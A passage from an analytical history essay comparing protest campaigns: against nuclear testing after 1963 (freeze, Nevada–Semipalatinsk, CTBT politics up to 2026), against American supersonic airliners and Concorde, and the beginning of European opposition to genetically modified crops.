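His argument begins with Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called "safeguards", which included an "aggressive" programme of underground tests and well-supported weapons laboratories. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senators that the treaty would prolong the American lead by confining the Soviets to underground tests, which were harder, more expensive and less familiar to them. General Curtis LeMay expected the military budget to rise as a result.

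Weapons scientists then learned to do underground almost everything they had once thought possible only in the open air. Stone's main example was the multiple-warhead missile, which can send each warhead to a different target. It let both countries add warheads much faster than they added missiles.

Stone is convincing about the safeguards, since the government kept its promise and spent more than $200 million a year on testing. He is less convincing about the wider arms race. McNamara told the Senate in 1963 that the United States would go from about 500 missiles to more than 1,700 by 1966, but Stone notes that Kennedy's government had set this goal in 1961. The 1963 treaty therefore can't have caused the build-up, though it failed to stop it. Stone also doesn't show that the treaty made multiple warheads arrive sooner, since without it the laboratories could have tested in the air as well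 as underground.

### How public concern collapsed

In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of problems people named. Boyer found the same decline in magazine articles, films and organisations. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. When SANE's board met in July 1966, nuclear tests and disarmament shared item nine of an agenda that was mostly about Vietnam. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

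Boyer offers several reasons why public concern about nuclear weapons faded. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television and no new scares about fallout in milk. The treaty and the thaw in relations with Moscow made war look less likely, and Boyer thinks this impression was partly correct. Officials promoted nuclear power as the atom's peaceful future. Strategists assured the public, in jargon that few outsiders could follow, that neither side would attack if both could retaliate. Then public attention shifted to the Vietnam War. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63 per cent of respondents listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2 per cent listed the danger of nuclear war.

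Stone thought the movement declined mainly because fallout ended. In his view, people can ignore the end of the world but not the chance that their own child will get cancer, so a movement built on fear of cancer could not survive on fear of nuclear war. The polls don't settle whether he was right, because pollsters asked about war, and few Americans had given fallout as their reason for wanting a ban. Vietnam cannot explain much of the early decline, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the United States greatly expanded the war there. But relations with Moscow improved in the same months that fallout ended, and nobody has managed to separate the two effects.

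### Did the treaty lead to later agreements?

Defenders of the treaty argue that it made further agreements possible. Latin American states renounced nuclear weapons in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring them, followed in 1968. In 1972 the two superpowers limited their missile defences and, for five years, their missile launchers. Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, also credits the 1963 treaty with preparing the way for later agreements.

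In the 1970s, one researcher quoted by Boyer observed that neither side had scrapped a weapons system except to replace it with a newer one, and the physicist Bernard Feld called the test ban an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

The defenders have better evidence in the treaty's preamble, which committed the three governments to seek an end to all nuclear test explosions. Countries without nuclear weapons kept reminding them of it. In 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to expire or be renewed, those countries obtained a promise of a complete test ban by 1996 as part of the agreement to extend that treaty indefinitely. The partial victory therefore helped later campaigners, but only after three decades and about 1,200 more American and Soviet tests.

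### The nuclear freeze campaign

American fear of nuclear war returned around 1980, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened and officials under President Ronald Reagan spoke of surviving and even winning such a war. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on each side. Supporters called this a freeze. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot paper, and the same terms applied to both countries.

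About a million people came to the campaign's rally in Central Park in June 1982. That year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, with Arizona the exception. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

None of these votes bound the government. In the same month, the House also released money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and a year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had supported it. The United States carried out about 18 underground tests a year throughout this period.

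Researchers disagree about how the campaign affected Reagan's policy. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf credits it with pushing his government into serious talks on long-range missiles. The sociologist David Meyer is more sceptical. He argues that the government calmed the public by softening its language and opening negotiations, while members of Congress backed a weaker version of the freeze that let them keep funding new weapons. Reed argues that the movement influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and so contributed to the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's admirers attribute the same treaty to his military build-up.

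Knopf and Meyer disagree less about the facts than about their significance, since a government that opens talks to quiet its critics has still opened talks. The timing suggests that the freeze campaign had some influence on the talks. Reagan proposed them in May 1982, two months after senators introduced a freeze resolution. The 1987 treaty is harder to credit to the American campaign, which had faded by then, and Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 is a more obvious cause. The freeze campaign had almost no effect on testing, although it was much larger than anything SANE had organised in the 1950s.

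### The Nevada–Semipalatinsk movement

A campaign in Soviet Kazakhstan did better. The Soviet Union had tested weapons near the city of Semipalatinsk since 1949, and in February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground explosions there. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov used a scheduled appearance on live television to denounce the leaks and invite viewers to a meeting in the capital, and thousands came. The movement they founded called itself Nevada–Semipalatinsk, after the main American and Soviet test sites, and collected more than a million signatures.

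The Soviet government cancelled 11 of the 18 tests it had planned for 1989 and carried out its last test at Semipalatinsk that October. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site on 29 August 1991.

The movement had advantages that American campaigners lacked. Gorbachev had loosened censorship and had suspended Soviet tests once before, from 1985 to 1987. Writers, miners and local Communist officials backed the demand, and many Kazakhs resented Moscow for using their land. The cancellations of 1989 are the best evidence of the movement's influence, because they came within months of its first meeting and while the Soviet state still functioned. The closure is weaker evidence, because Nazarbayev ordered it just after a failed coup had wrecked the central government's authority. The Soviet military also had another site in the Arctic, where it carried out one more test in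 October 1990.

That was the last Soviet test. Gorbachev declared a new moratorium in October 1991, which took away the best argument that American supporters of testing had. Congress imposed a temporary halt the following year, and President Bill Clinton extended it. The last American test, code-named Divider, took place in Nevada in September 1992.

### The comprehensive treaty and its 44 vetoes

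Governments then negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. They met at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision, and India blocked agreement on the treaty. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, where India had no veto, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

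They had avoided one veto, but any of 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors, could still hold up the treaty for everyone. It cannot enter into force until all 44 have signed and ratified it. Britain, China and Russia wanted this rule so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside the ban while others obeyed it.

The rule is demanding. If each country independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, a treaty that needed three ratifications, as the 1963 one did, would have an 86 per cent chance of entering into force, while one that needed 44 would have a chance of about 10 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, but that may make entry into force even less likely, because some are waiting for their rivals to ratify.

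By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty still needed ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

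The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999. The treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the required two-thirds, although polls that year found about four in five Americans in favour. Opponents argued that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat without being caught. Public support put little pressure on senators, because hardly any of them expected to lose a seat over the issue. Clinton also could not repeat Kennedy's bargain with the Joint Chiefs, because the new treaty banned underground tests.

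### The moratorium under threat, 2025–2026

Countries have largely observed the ban on nuclear tests, even though the treaty banning all of them is not in force. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in September 2017.

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, defended resuming tests. But Losey reported that four days after the announcement the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion. Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would keep to the treaty but respond if the United States or another party tested, according to Zakharova (2026), in *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным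 испытаниям*.

Eleven months later the United States had still not carried out a nuclear test, and Trump had not repeated the threat, the Council on Foreign Relations noted. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off a large chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of "decoupled" nuclear tests. In a decoupled test the bomb hangs in a large chamber instead of sitting tightly against the rock. The empty space muffles the shock that reaches distant instruments, so a big explosion looks like a small one. The agency repeated an American accusation that China had carried out such a test in June 2020 (NNSA 2026).

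The accusation is difficult to check. Data from the treaty's monitoring network are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and very small tests remain hard to identify from a distance. On-site inspectors could do better, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an inspection in Namibia, where no nuclear test had taken place, according to the head of the treaty's organisation in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (2026) reports that the American government has sought reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China.

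In August 2026 the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the General Assembly that any resumption of nuclear testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. "Even contemplating such a course is dangerous," she said (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). She was speaking at a meeting for the International Day against Nuclear Tests, which falls on the anniversary of the closure of the Semipalatinsk test site.

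### What was missing after 1963

Campaigners against underground tests faced many of the same governments as before but had lost two earlier advantages. American parents no longer heard that new American tests were putting strontium into their children's milk. Compliance was also harder to check, because a well-contained underground test doesn't scatter radioactive evidence across borders as an atmospheric test does.

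Both changes happened at once, so comparing the periods before and after 1963 cannot show which mattered more. The Semipalatinsk campaign suggests that visible harm could be enough to stop testing under favourable conditions. Leaks in 1989 endangered nearby families again, and campaigners asked their own government to stop testing whether or not other countries did, so they did not have to address the risk that those countries would cheat. When the US Senate considered a test ban treaty ten years later, voters saw no harm from testing, and opponents could concentrate on the risk of cheating.

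The generals also had more to lose from a complete ban than from the partial ban of 1963. The nuclear powers did not accept a complete ban, even informally, until the Cold War was ending.

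## Supersonic airliners in the United States and Europe

Anyone living under the route of a supersonic airliner would hear a bang like close thunder each time it passed, whereas campaigners had needed laboratories to show that invisible fallout had reached children's milk.

In the 1960s the American government paid companies to develop an airliner that flew faster than sound, and the British and French governments jointly funded another. Campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic wanted these projects cancelled and supersonic flights kept away from land. The American campaigners achieved both aims when Congress ended the funding in 1971 and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the country in 1973. The European aircraft, Concorde, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, although only two airlines bought it.

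### The sonic boom

A flying aircraft pushes air aside, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound, about 660 miles per hour in the cold air above 40,000 feet. When an aircraft flies faster than this, the air piles up into shock waves, or sudden jumps in pressure, which trail behind the aircraft in a widening cone. People hear a boom when the edge of the cone passes over them. A large aircraft usually makes two bangs in quick succession, one from its nose and one from its tail.

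An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not just when it breaks the sound barrier, so everyone in a long strip of country beneath it hears the boom. *Quieting the Boom* (Benson, 2013), a NASA history of the problem, gives a rule of thumb that the strip is a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. The boom from an airliner at 60,000 feet would therefore reach a strip about 60 miles wide. Over 2,000 miles, it would disturb about 120,000 square miles, an area larger than the United Kingdom.

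Engineers measure a sonic boom by how much it raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal air pressure is about 2,116 psf, so a boom of 2 psf raises it by only about 0.1 per cent, but the boom is startling because the rise is almost instantaneous.

Military jets had made sonic booms familiar before anyone built a supersonic airliner. Between 1956 and 1968 Americans filed 38,831 claims against the Air Force for boom damage. The Air Force accepted 14,006 of them at least in part, mostly for broken windows and cracked plaster.

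### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

Most Americans tolerated occasional sonic booms from military aircraft as a burden of the Cold War. The FAA needed to know whether they would also tolerate booms from airliners several times a day. In 1961 and 1962 it took part in a test in which military aircraft made 87 supersonic flights over St. Louis. The booms annoyed about 35 per cent of the residents interviewed. The FAA then planned a longer test in Oklahoma City.

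The FAA chose the city without asking its residents or elected officials, according to Slate (2014), but the chamber of commerce held a dinner to celebrate. One in four local jobs was in aircraft manufacturing, so the FAA could hardly have found a friendlier city. From February to July 1964, military jets produced 1,253 sonic booms over the city, usually eight a day. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week.

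Borsky's *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* reports a survey of almost 3,000 adults, each interviewed three times. The interviewers presented the survey as a general study of life in the area, and most people brought up the booms themselves. The interviewers then asked people whether they could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely.

The share of people who said they could live with the booms fell from more than 90 per cent in the first round of interviews to 81 per cent in the second and 73 per cent in the third. Over the same period, the share who were seriously annoyed rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The typical boom near the flight path also grew stronger, from 1.13 to 1.60 pounds per square foot, and Borsky thought this explained most of the extra annoyance. But the FAA weakened the booms for part of July without any apparent effect on public reaction,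 so people may have become tired of them.

About a quarter of residents could not accept the booms. This figure may be too high, because Borsky left out the 29 per cent of people who thought it improper to complain, and they reported less annoyance than others. In other ways it is probably too low as a guide to the rest of the country, because the city depended on aviation, there were no booms at night, and the airliner Boeing eventually designed would have made stronger booms than most of those in the test.

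People's tolerance also varied with their beliefs. Among residents who thought the airliner was essential to the country, local booms were necessary and booms did no damage, 92 per cent could accept the booms at the end of the test. Among those with the opposite beliefs, only 57 per cent could. Annoyance at the noise may have led some people to decide that the airliner was unnecessary. But if the beliefs came first, campaigners could make the same boom less tolerable by persuading people that the aircraft was a waste of money.

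Borsky wrote that an "overwhelming majority", 73 per cent, could learn to live with the booms. Primack and von Hippel (1974), two physicists who sympathised with the aircraft's critics, took the opposite view of that figure in *The Supersonic Transport*. They also pointed to more than 15,000 complaints and almost 5,000 claims for damage. An FAA official and an engineer who introduced Borsky's report asked how large a majority the government would need before it could call the booms acceptable, which the survey could not establish.

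### An airliner that kept getting heavier

President Kennedy committed the government to an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, shortly after Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes. He told Congress that the project might fail because of technical problems, poor economics or unacceptable sonic booms. The Stanford Research Institute, which prepared the government's market estimates, had found "no economic justification" for the aircraft. Kennedy went ahead mainly because he did not want the Europeans or the Soviets to take the lead.

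Kennedy's proposal called for an aircraft weighing 350,000 pounds, with a sonic boom of less than 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) while cruising. Boeing won the design competition with an aircraft whose wings swung backwards in flight, but the machinery for moving them was too heavy. By 1969 the aircraft had become a fixed-wing design weighing 750,000 pounds, with an expected boom of 2 psf while cruising and 3.5 psf while accelerating. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 psf to close thunder or an explosion.

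A heavier aircraft needs more lift, which strengthens its sonic boom, but Boeing could not make a smaller aircraft profitable. As one official told the *New York Times* in 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

### The Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom

The Swedish aeronautical engineer Bo Lundberg had been arguing against supersonic airliners since 1960. One of his articles interested William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped run a particle accelerator at Harvard and MIT. Shurcliff then saw a letter opposing the aircraft from John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, and visited him. They found that nobody had organised opposition, so in March 1967 they founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom.

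Shurcliff ran the League from his house, working four or five hours on most weekday evenings and also at weekends. He typed the letters and press releases himself because it was quicker than using a secretary. When a rented addressing machine kept going wrong, he built his own from wood, hinges, rubber bands and a bicycle handlebar grip. He and his son could use it to address newsletters to all 4,000 members in four hours.

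He sent press releases to about 200 newspapers, and in 1967 and 1968 an average of five papers a day used them. Many printed his maps of "bang zones", which let readers see whether they lived under a likely route. He also wrote a handbook on the sonic boom. In 1970 he expanded it with Friends of the Earth, a new environmental group, and it then sold more than 100,000 copies. The League bought another 10,000 at 16 cents each and mailed them to members of Congress, airline officials and others.

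The League's finances were equally modest. Shurcliff and a few others spent $7,000 on two half-page advertisements in the *New York Times*, and an anonymous reader responded by donating $10,000. When the League ran short, a request at the bottom of a newsletter usually raised about the same amount. Even so, Primack and von Hippel report that the League provided most of the money for the campaign against the American aircraft and about a third for the British campaign against Concorde.

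The League's message was about one harm, which people could understand without knowing about the upper atmosphere or airline finance. Accidents also helped the campaign. In mid-1968 a low-flying fighter broke 200 windows at the Air Force Academy and injured a dozen people, and a week later the *New York Times* published its first strong editorial against the sonic boom. That July President Lyndon Johnson signed a law requiring the FAA to control aircraft noise and sonic booms. The League deserves only part of the credit for this law, which also covered noise from ordinary jets around airports.

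### From noise to public money

Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the project when he became president in 1969. A committee of senior officials doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets and expected a very high percentage of people to find its booms intolerable. A panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin went further and recommended that the government end its support. In September Nixon decided to continue anyway, because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport".

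Nixon's government promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. The promise did not end the campaign, though it could have, much as the 1963 treaty took fallout out of the argument over nuclear tests. One reason was that the promise was hard to believe. In August 1970 Nixon told schoolchildren on television that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half, which would require supersonic flight over land.

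In early 1970 Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had worked on transport policy in the government, used a donation from a wealthy schoolteacher to bring the groups opposing the aircraft together as the Coalition Against the SST ("supersonic transport"). Environmental groups supplied lobbyists, and Shurcliff's League provided much of the later funding. The Coalition and two Senate aides persuaded 15 prominent economists to publish statements against the aircraft. They included Milton Friedman, the best-known American advocate of free markets, and John Kenneth Galbraith, who wanted a much larger role for government. The statements allowed conservatives who disliked subsidies to oppose the project without joining the environmental movement.

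Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, the aircraft's main opponent in Congress, used Nixon's reviews against him. In April 1970 he wrote to the members of the official committee to ask whether they had changed their minds. All replied that their views were much the same except Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, who told a congressman that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision.

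DuBridge also mentioned Garwin's secret report in public, and congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. He said the aircraft would make as much noise on the runway as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. It would reach 125 decibels on a scale for aircraft noise, while the limit for a new ordinary jet was 108. Every ten decibels multiply the sound energy by ten, so a gap of 17 means about 50 times the energy. Government technical witnesses agreed with his figures, although the Department of Transportation had tried to dispute them. Garwin also visited members of Congress, and an officer of the League credited a 90-minute conversation with winning the vote of Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire.

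The aircraft's supporters argued that it would create jobs. The Department of Transportation sent every congressman a map of the contracts his state would receive. George Eads, a Princeton economist, replied with a map for the Coalition that compared those contracts with each state's share of the taxes and showed that all but a few states would lose money.

### Ozone and climate

In May 1970 Russell Train, whom Nixon had appointed to chair the new Council on Environmental Quality, testified before Proxmire's committee. He warned that 500 supersonic airliners could, over several years, raise the amount of water in part of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 per cent. The added water might warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.

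Scientists had raised these possibilities before, but an aide to Proxmire thought Train had given them a "stamp of seriousness". Scientists who met that summer largely agreed there was reason for concern. In 1971 the Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston argued that the main threat to ozone came from nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. In 1974 Primack and von Hippel wrote that the nitrogen oxides might be a much more serious problem than people had believed, and the water vapour perhaps a less serious one.

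Senator Barry Goldwater complained of "scare techniques" and compared the critics to scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Nixon was more accommodating and pledged in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* that the aircraft would not go into production until "all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied".

This was a reasonable answer to the ozone argument, because Congress was paying for only two prototypes, which could not do much to the atmosphere. It did not work against the economists, whose objection applied to the prototypes too. The atmospheric claims probably helped the campaign most by bringing in environmental groups and press attention.

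### The votes of 1969 to 1971

Congress had to approve money for the aircraft every year or so, so its opponents could keep trying. In 1967 only 19 senators voted with Proxmire. Warren Magnuson, who represented Boeing's home state of Washington, boasted that he could have won half of them over if he had needed to. Except for the House vote of May 1970, the later figures come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

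| Date and chamber | Decision | Against the aircraft | For the aircraft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969, Senate | Kept the funding | 22 | 58 | Voteview |
| May 1970, House | Passed the funding | 172 | 176 | Primack and von Hippel |
| 3 December 1970, Senate | Removed $289.9 million | 52 | 41 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971, House | Removed further funding | 217 | 204 | Voteview |
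| 24 March 1971, Senate | Refused to restore the funding | 51 | 46 | Voteview |
| 19 May 1971, Senate | Refused to revive the project | 58 | 37 | Voteview |

The Senate turned against the aircraft within a year, almost entirely because sitting senators changed their minds. After the November 1970 elections, seven of the 11 new senators voted against the aircraft, the same number as among the people they replaced, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. The election campaign still mattered, because environmentalists raised the issue in many states and candidates pressed sitting senators to take a position. Some senators may have promised to vote against the aircraft because they assumed it would survive anyway.

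The House still supported the American supersonic airliner project in December 1970, which helped the administration keep it alive until the following March. The House then voted against it twice on the same day, the second time by 215 to 204. Before the Senate vote, NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance* put the spending so far at $864 million over seven years, and Nixon was reportedly telephoning wavering senators. He still lost 17 Republicans, more than a third of his party in the Senate.

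William Magruder, who ran the programme, saw no sign that private companies would keep it going and doubted that the banks would lend the money (The Press' *S.S.T. Project Likely to Die After Senate Vote* (1971)). In May supporters tried to revive it with $85.3 million in a supplementary spending bill. The Senate removed this money too, then voted 92 to 3 to pay the manufacturers and airlines for ending the project (The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971)).

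### Concorde

Concorde made the same kind of boom and had similar opponents. Richard Wiggs founded the Anti-Concorde Project in Britain in the 1960s, and like Shurcliff he ran newspaper advertisements on a small budget. But in November 1962 the British and French governments had signed a treaty to build the aircraft together that had no withdrawal clause. When a Labour government took office in 1964 and wanted to cancel, its lawyers warned that France could sue in the International Court of Justice, and the government decided to continue.

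British and French campaigners also had no equivalent of the Senate, where 17 Republicans voted against a president of their own party on a single item in a spending bill. A British government with a majority in Parliament could usually count on its members to approve its spending. Even if Wiggs had persuaded one government, the other could have held it to the treaty.

The two projects were at different stages as well. Concorde first flew in 1969 and had flown supersonically more than a hundred times by January 1971, according to Arena, an American magazine. Boeing had not finished a prototype. American senators could refuse to pay for an aircraft that did not yet exist, while British and French ministers would have had to scrap a working one in which both countries had invested their prestige.

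The campaign did better at limiting where Concorde could fly. Several European countries restricted supersonic flight over land, and the FAA banned it in 1973. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to "significant public backlash" from people who heard the test booms of the 1960s and 1970s. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, but it had to slow down before it reached land.

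This left few profitable routes. Airlines had taken more than 70 options on Concorde, but Pan American and Trans World Airlines gave theirs up in January 1973, and only the British and French state airlines bought it. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes, and 14 entered airline service. The bans "greatly limited" Concorde's ability to earn money, according to a NASA article in Energy Daily. Concorde also carried only about 100 passengers and used a great deal of fuel, which became much more expensive after the oil crisis of late 1973. The Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers only from 1975 to 1978 (Elmiligui and Cliff (2021), in *Low Boom Aircraft and the Future of Commercial Supersonic Transports*).

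### The fight over landing at New York

New York was the most valuable destination left for Concorde, so the plane's American opponents tried to keep it out of the city. They now objected to engine noise around the airport, because the overland ban had already dealt with the sonic boom. In February 1976 the American transport secretary, William Coleman, allowed a 16-month trial of flights to Washington and New York. Flights to Washington began in May, but the Port Authority, which ran New York's Kennedy Airport, refused to let Concorde land there while it studied the noise.

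Residents near the airport supported the refusal, and some drove in slow convoys to block its roads. British Airways and Air France sued, and judges ruled that the Port Authority had delayed unreasonably. In October 1977, the Supreme Court declined to keep the ban in place, and regular flights began the following month.

The Port Authority had a veto, but a weak one, because federal courts could overrule it. The opponents won a delay of about a year and a half. In 1978 the FAA set noise limits for supersonic aircraft but exempted every Concorde flown before 1980. It also tightened protection from sonic booms by forbidding aircraft flying to or from American airports to create offshore booms that reached the coast.

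### Cost or protest?

Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, argues that the sonic boom was the key to the opponents' victory. These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the boom was one reason the aircraft could not be profitable. The FAA's market forecasts had assumed supersonic flights over land. Once Nixon's government ruled these out, airlines could use the aircraft on fewer routes and had less reason to buy it.

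Cost alone does not explain why the Senate turned against the aircraft when it did. Congress had funded the project even though analysts had doubted its economics since before Kennedy's announcement. In December 1969, when the official committee's damaging papers were already public, the Senate still backed the aircraft by 58 votes to 22. It voted against the aircraft a year later, after the first Earth Day, the creation of the Coalition and an election in which the aircraft was an issue. The economy had also weakened and the budget was tight, so some senators might have turned against the project without a campaign, although budget pressure does not explain why they chose this project to cut.

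Concorde's survival is further evidence that cost alone does not explain the American cancellation. Concorde's economics were at least as bad, yet Britain and France paid to finish it. But this does not show that the American campaign was better, because the treaty, the British and French systems of government and the working prototype all made Concorde harder to stop. Any of these might have defeated Shurcliff too.

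The campaign probably decided the votes of March 1971, because they were close. If three senators or seven representatives had changed sides, their chamber would have voted for the aircraft. A campaign that had kept the aircraft on front pages for more than a year could easily have moved that many. The campaign had less influence on whether Americans would ever fly in the aircraft. If Congress had paid for the prototypes, Boeing would have been looking for buyers during the oil crisis, when other airlines were refusing Concorde. The government would also have had to subsidise production, and Congress could have ended the project at that point.

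Cost explains the overland ban less well, because there is no need to ban flights that would lose money anyway. Some of the credit for the ban belongs to the Oklahoma City residents who complained about the boom three years before the League existed. Their complaints did not settle the matter, and as late as 1968 the head of the FAA's supersonic programme said that people would come to accept the boom. Shurcliff turned a complaint from a few test cities into a national issue while the government was still deciding what to allow.

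### The overland ban since 2025

The ban lasted for more than half a century without serious challenge. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order. The FAA did not announce its proposal until 30 June 2026. The public had until 17 August to comment (Knobbe Martens).

The proposal would remove the speed limit but keep most of the protection from noise. Civil aircraft could fly faster than sound over the United States if they raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 psf, about a tenth of the typical boom near the flight path in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City test. Operators would have to show the FAA that they could stay within this pressure limit, but would not need permission for each flight.

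One way to do this is called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, which bends shock waves upwards as they descend. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound in the right weather, the waves turn back before reaching the ground. People below may hear a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025 with its small test aircraft, the XB-1.

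Mach cutoff limits an aircraft's speed. Benson puts the limit for avoiding a boom at about 1.15 times the speed of sound in standard conditions without wind. At high altitude this is about 760 miles per hour, compared with about 560 for an ordinary airliner, and would shorten the cruising part of a journey by about a quarter. According to *Return of the Mach* (Mc Loughlin, 2025), Boom Supersonic wants to halve flight times. The company could not do that over land with Mach cutoff, and an aircraft like Concorde would still have to slow down at the coast.

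NASA is trying to make faster flight quieter with an experimental aircraft, the X-59. An aircraft's nose, wings, engines and tail produce many small shock waves, which normally merge into two strong ones on the way down. NASA has shaped the X-59 to reduce the boom to what AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) describes as a "thump". The aircraft was making test flights in California in March 2026, and NASA plans to use it to study how communities react. The FAA thinks the method needs more research, and its proposal would not allow any thump above 0.11 psf.

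Airlines would also need further rules before they could use new supersonic aircraft. The FAA has not yet set airport noise limits for them, and it does not expect manufacturers to apply for approval of a new type because of this rule alone. It said in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) that it would propose another rule later in the year, and Trump's order requires final noise standards by June 2027. Congress was also considering a Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act in August 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

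Established environmental groups have opposed the return of supersonic flight. Common Dreams (2019) reported that 38 environmental and public-health groups came out against it in August 2018, and cited a forecast that a new fleet could expose parts of the country to 150 to 200 booms a day. In 2026 the Sierra Club and the legal organisation Earthjustice urged the FAA to keep the ban, calling the proposal a "boom-doggle". They warned about noise and harm to wildlife, but also emphasised the climate, saying that supersonic aircraft burn seven to nine times as much fuel as ordinary ones for the benefit of wealthy passengers.

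The FAA's noise limit makes opponents' task harder. Shurcliff could show people on a map that they would hear the aircraft. If nobody on the ground could hear an aircraft, its opponents would have to rely more on its emissions, which do no particular harm to the people living under its route.

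## Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified crops won most of what they demanded in the late 1990s. They succeeded even though a modified soybean looks and tastes like any other, whereas people could hear supersonic airliners overhead. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand food, and the European Union approved no new modified plants for more than five years. European farmers still grow hardly any modified crops.

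### What the first crops offered

Scientists make a genetically modified crop by changing a plant's DNA directly, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Ordinary plant breeders instead cross related plants and choose the best offspring. Most early genetically modified crops had one of two new traits. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, sold a soybean that survived the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Other companies sold maize with a bacterial gene that made the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars.

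Both traits could save farmers work or chemicals, but shoppers got food that was no tastier or healthier and not noticeably cheaper. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of these foods. In the 1999 survey he analysed, Europeans tolerated the risks of genetic engineering when they expected to benefit. They supported using it to make medicines and were roughly neutral about modified crops, but opposed modified food.

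### The trigger events of 1996–1999

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people and killed some of them. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. Two weeks later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of Monsanto's genetically modified soybeans.

Modified soybeans were only about 2 per cent of the American harvest that year, but traders mixed them with ordinary ones, and more than half of processed foods contained soya. Shoppers therefore could not tell which products to avoid. Greenpeace activists were waiting when the first shipments reached European ports that autumn.

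The timing helped the campaign, because officials were again saying they had no evidence of danger. INRA, the French agricultural research institute, also stressed in a report that modified crops had coincided with health scares, according to Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003).

Mad cow disease alone did not turn British shoppers against modified food. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes and labelled as such. Its can was larger than an ordinary one but the price was the same. The purée sold well for more than two years after the mad cow announcement. British shoppers in 1996 and 1997 were evidently willing to buy a modified food if it was cheap and they had a choice.

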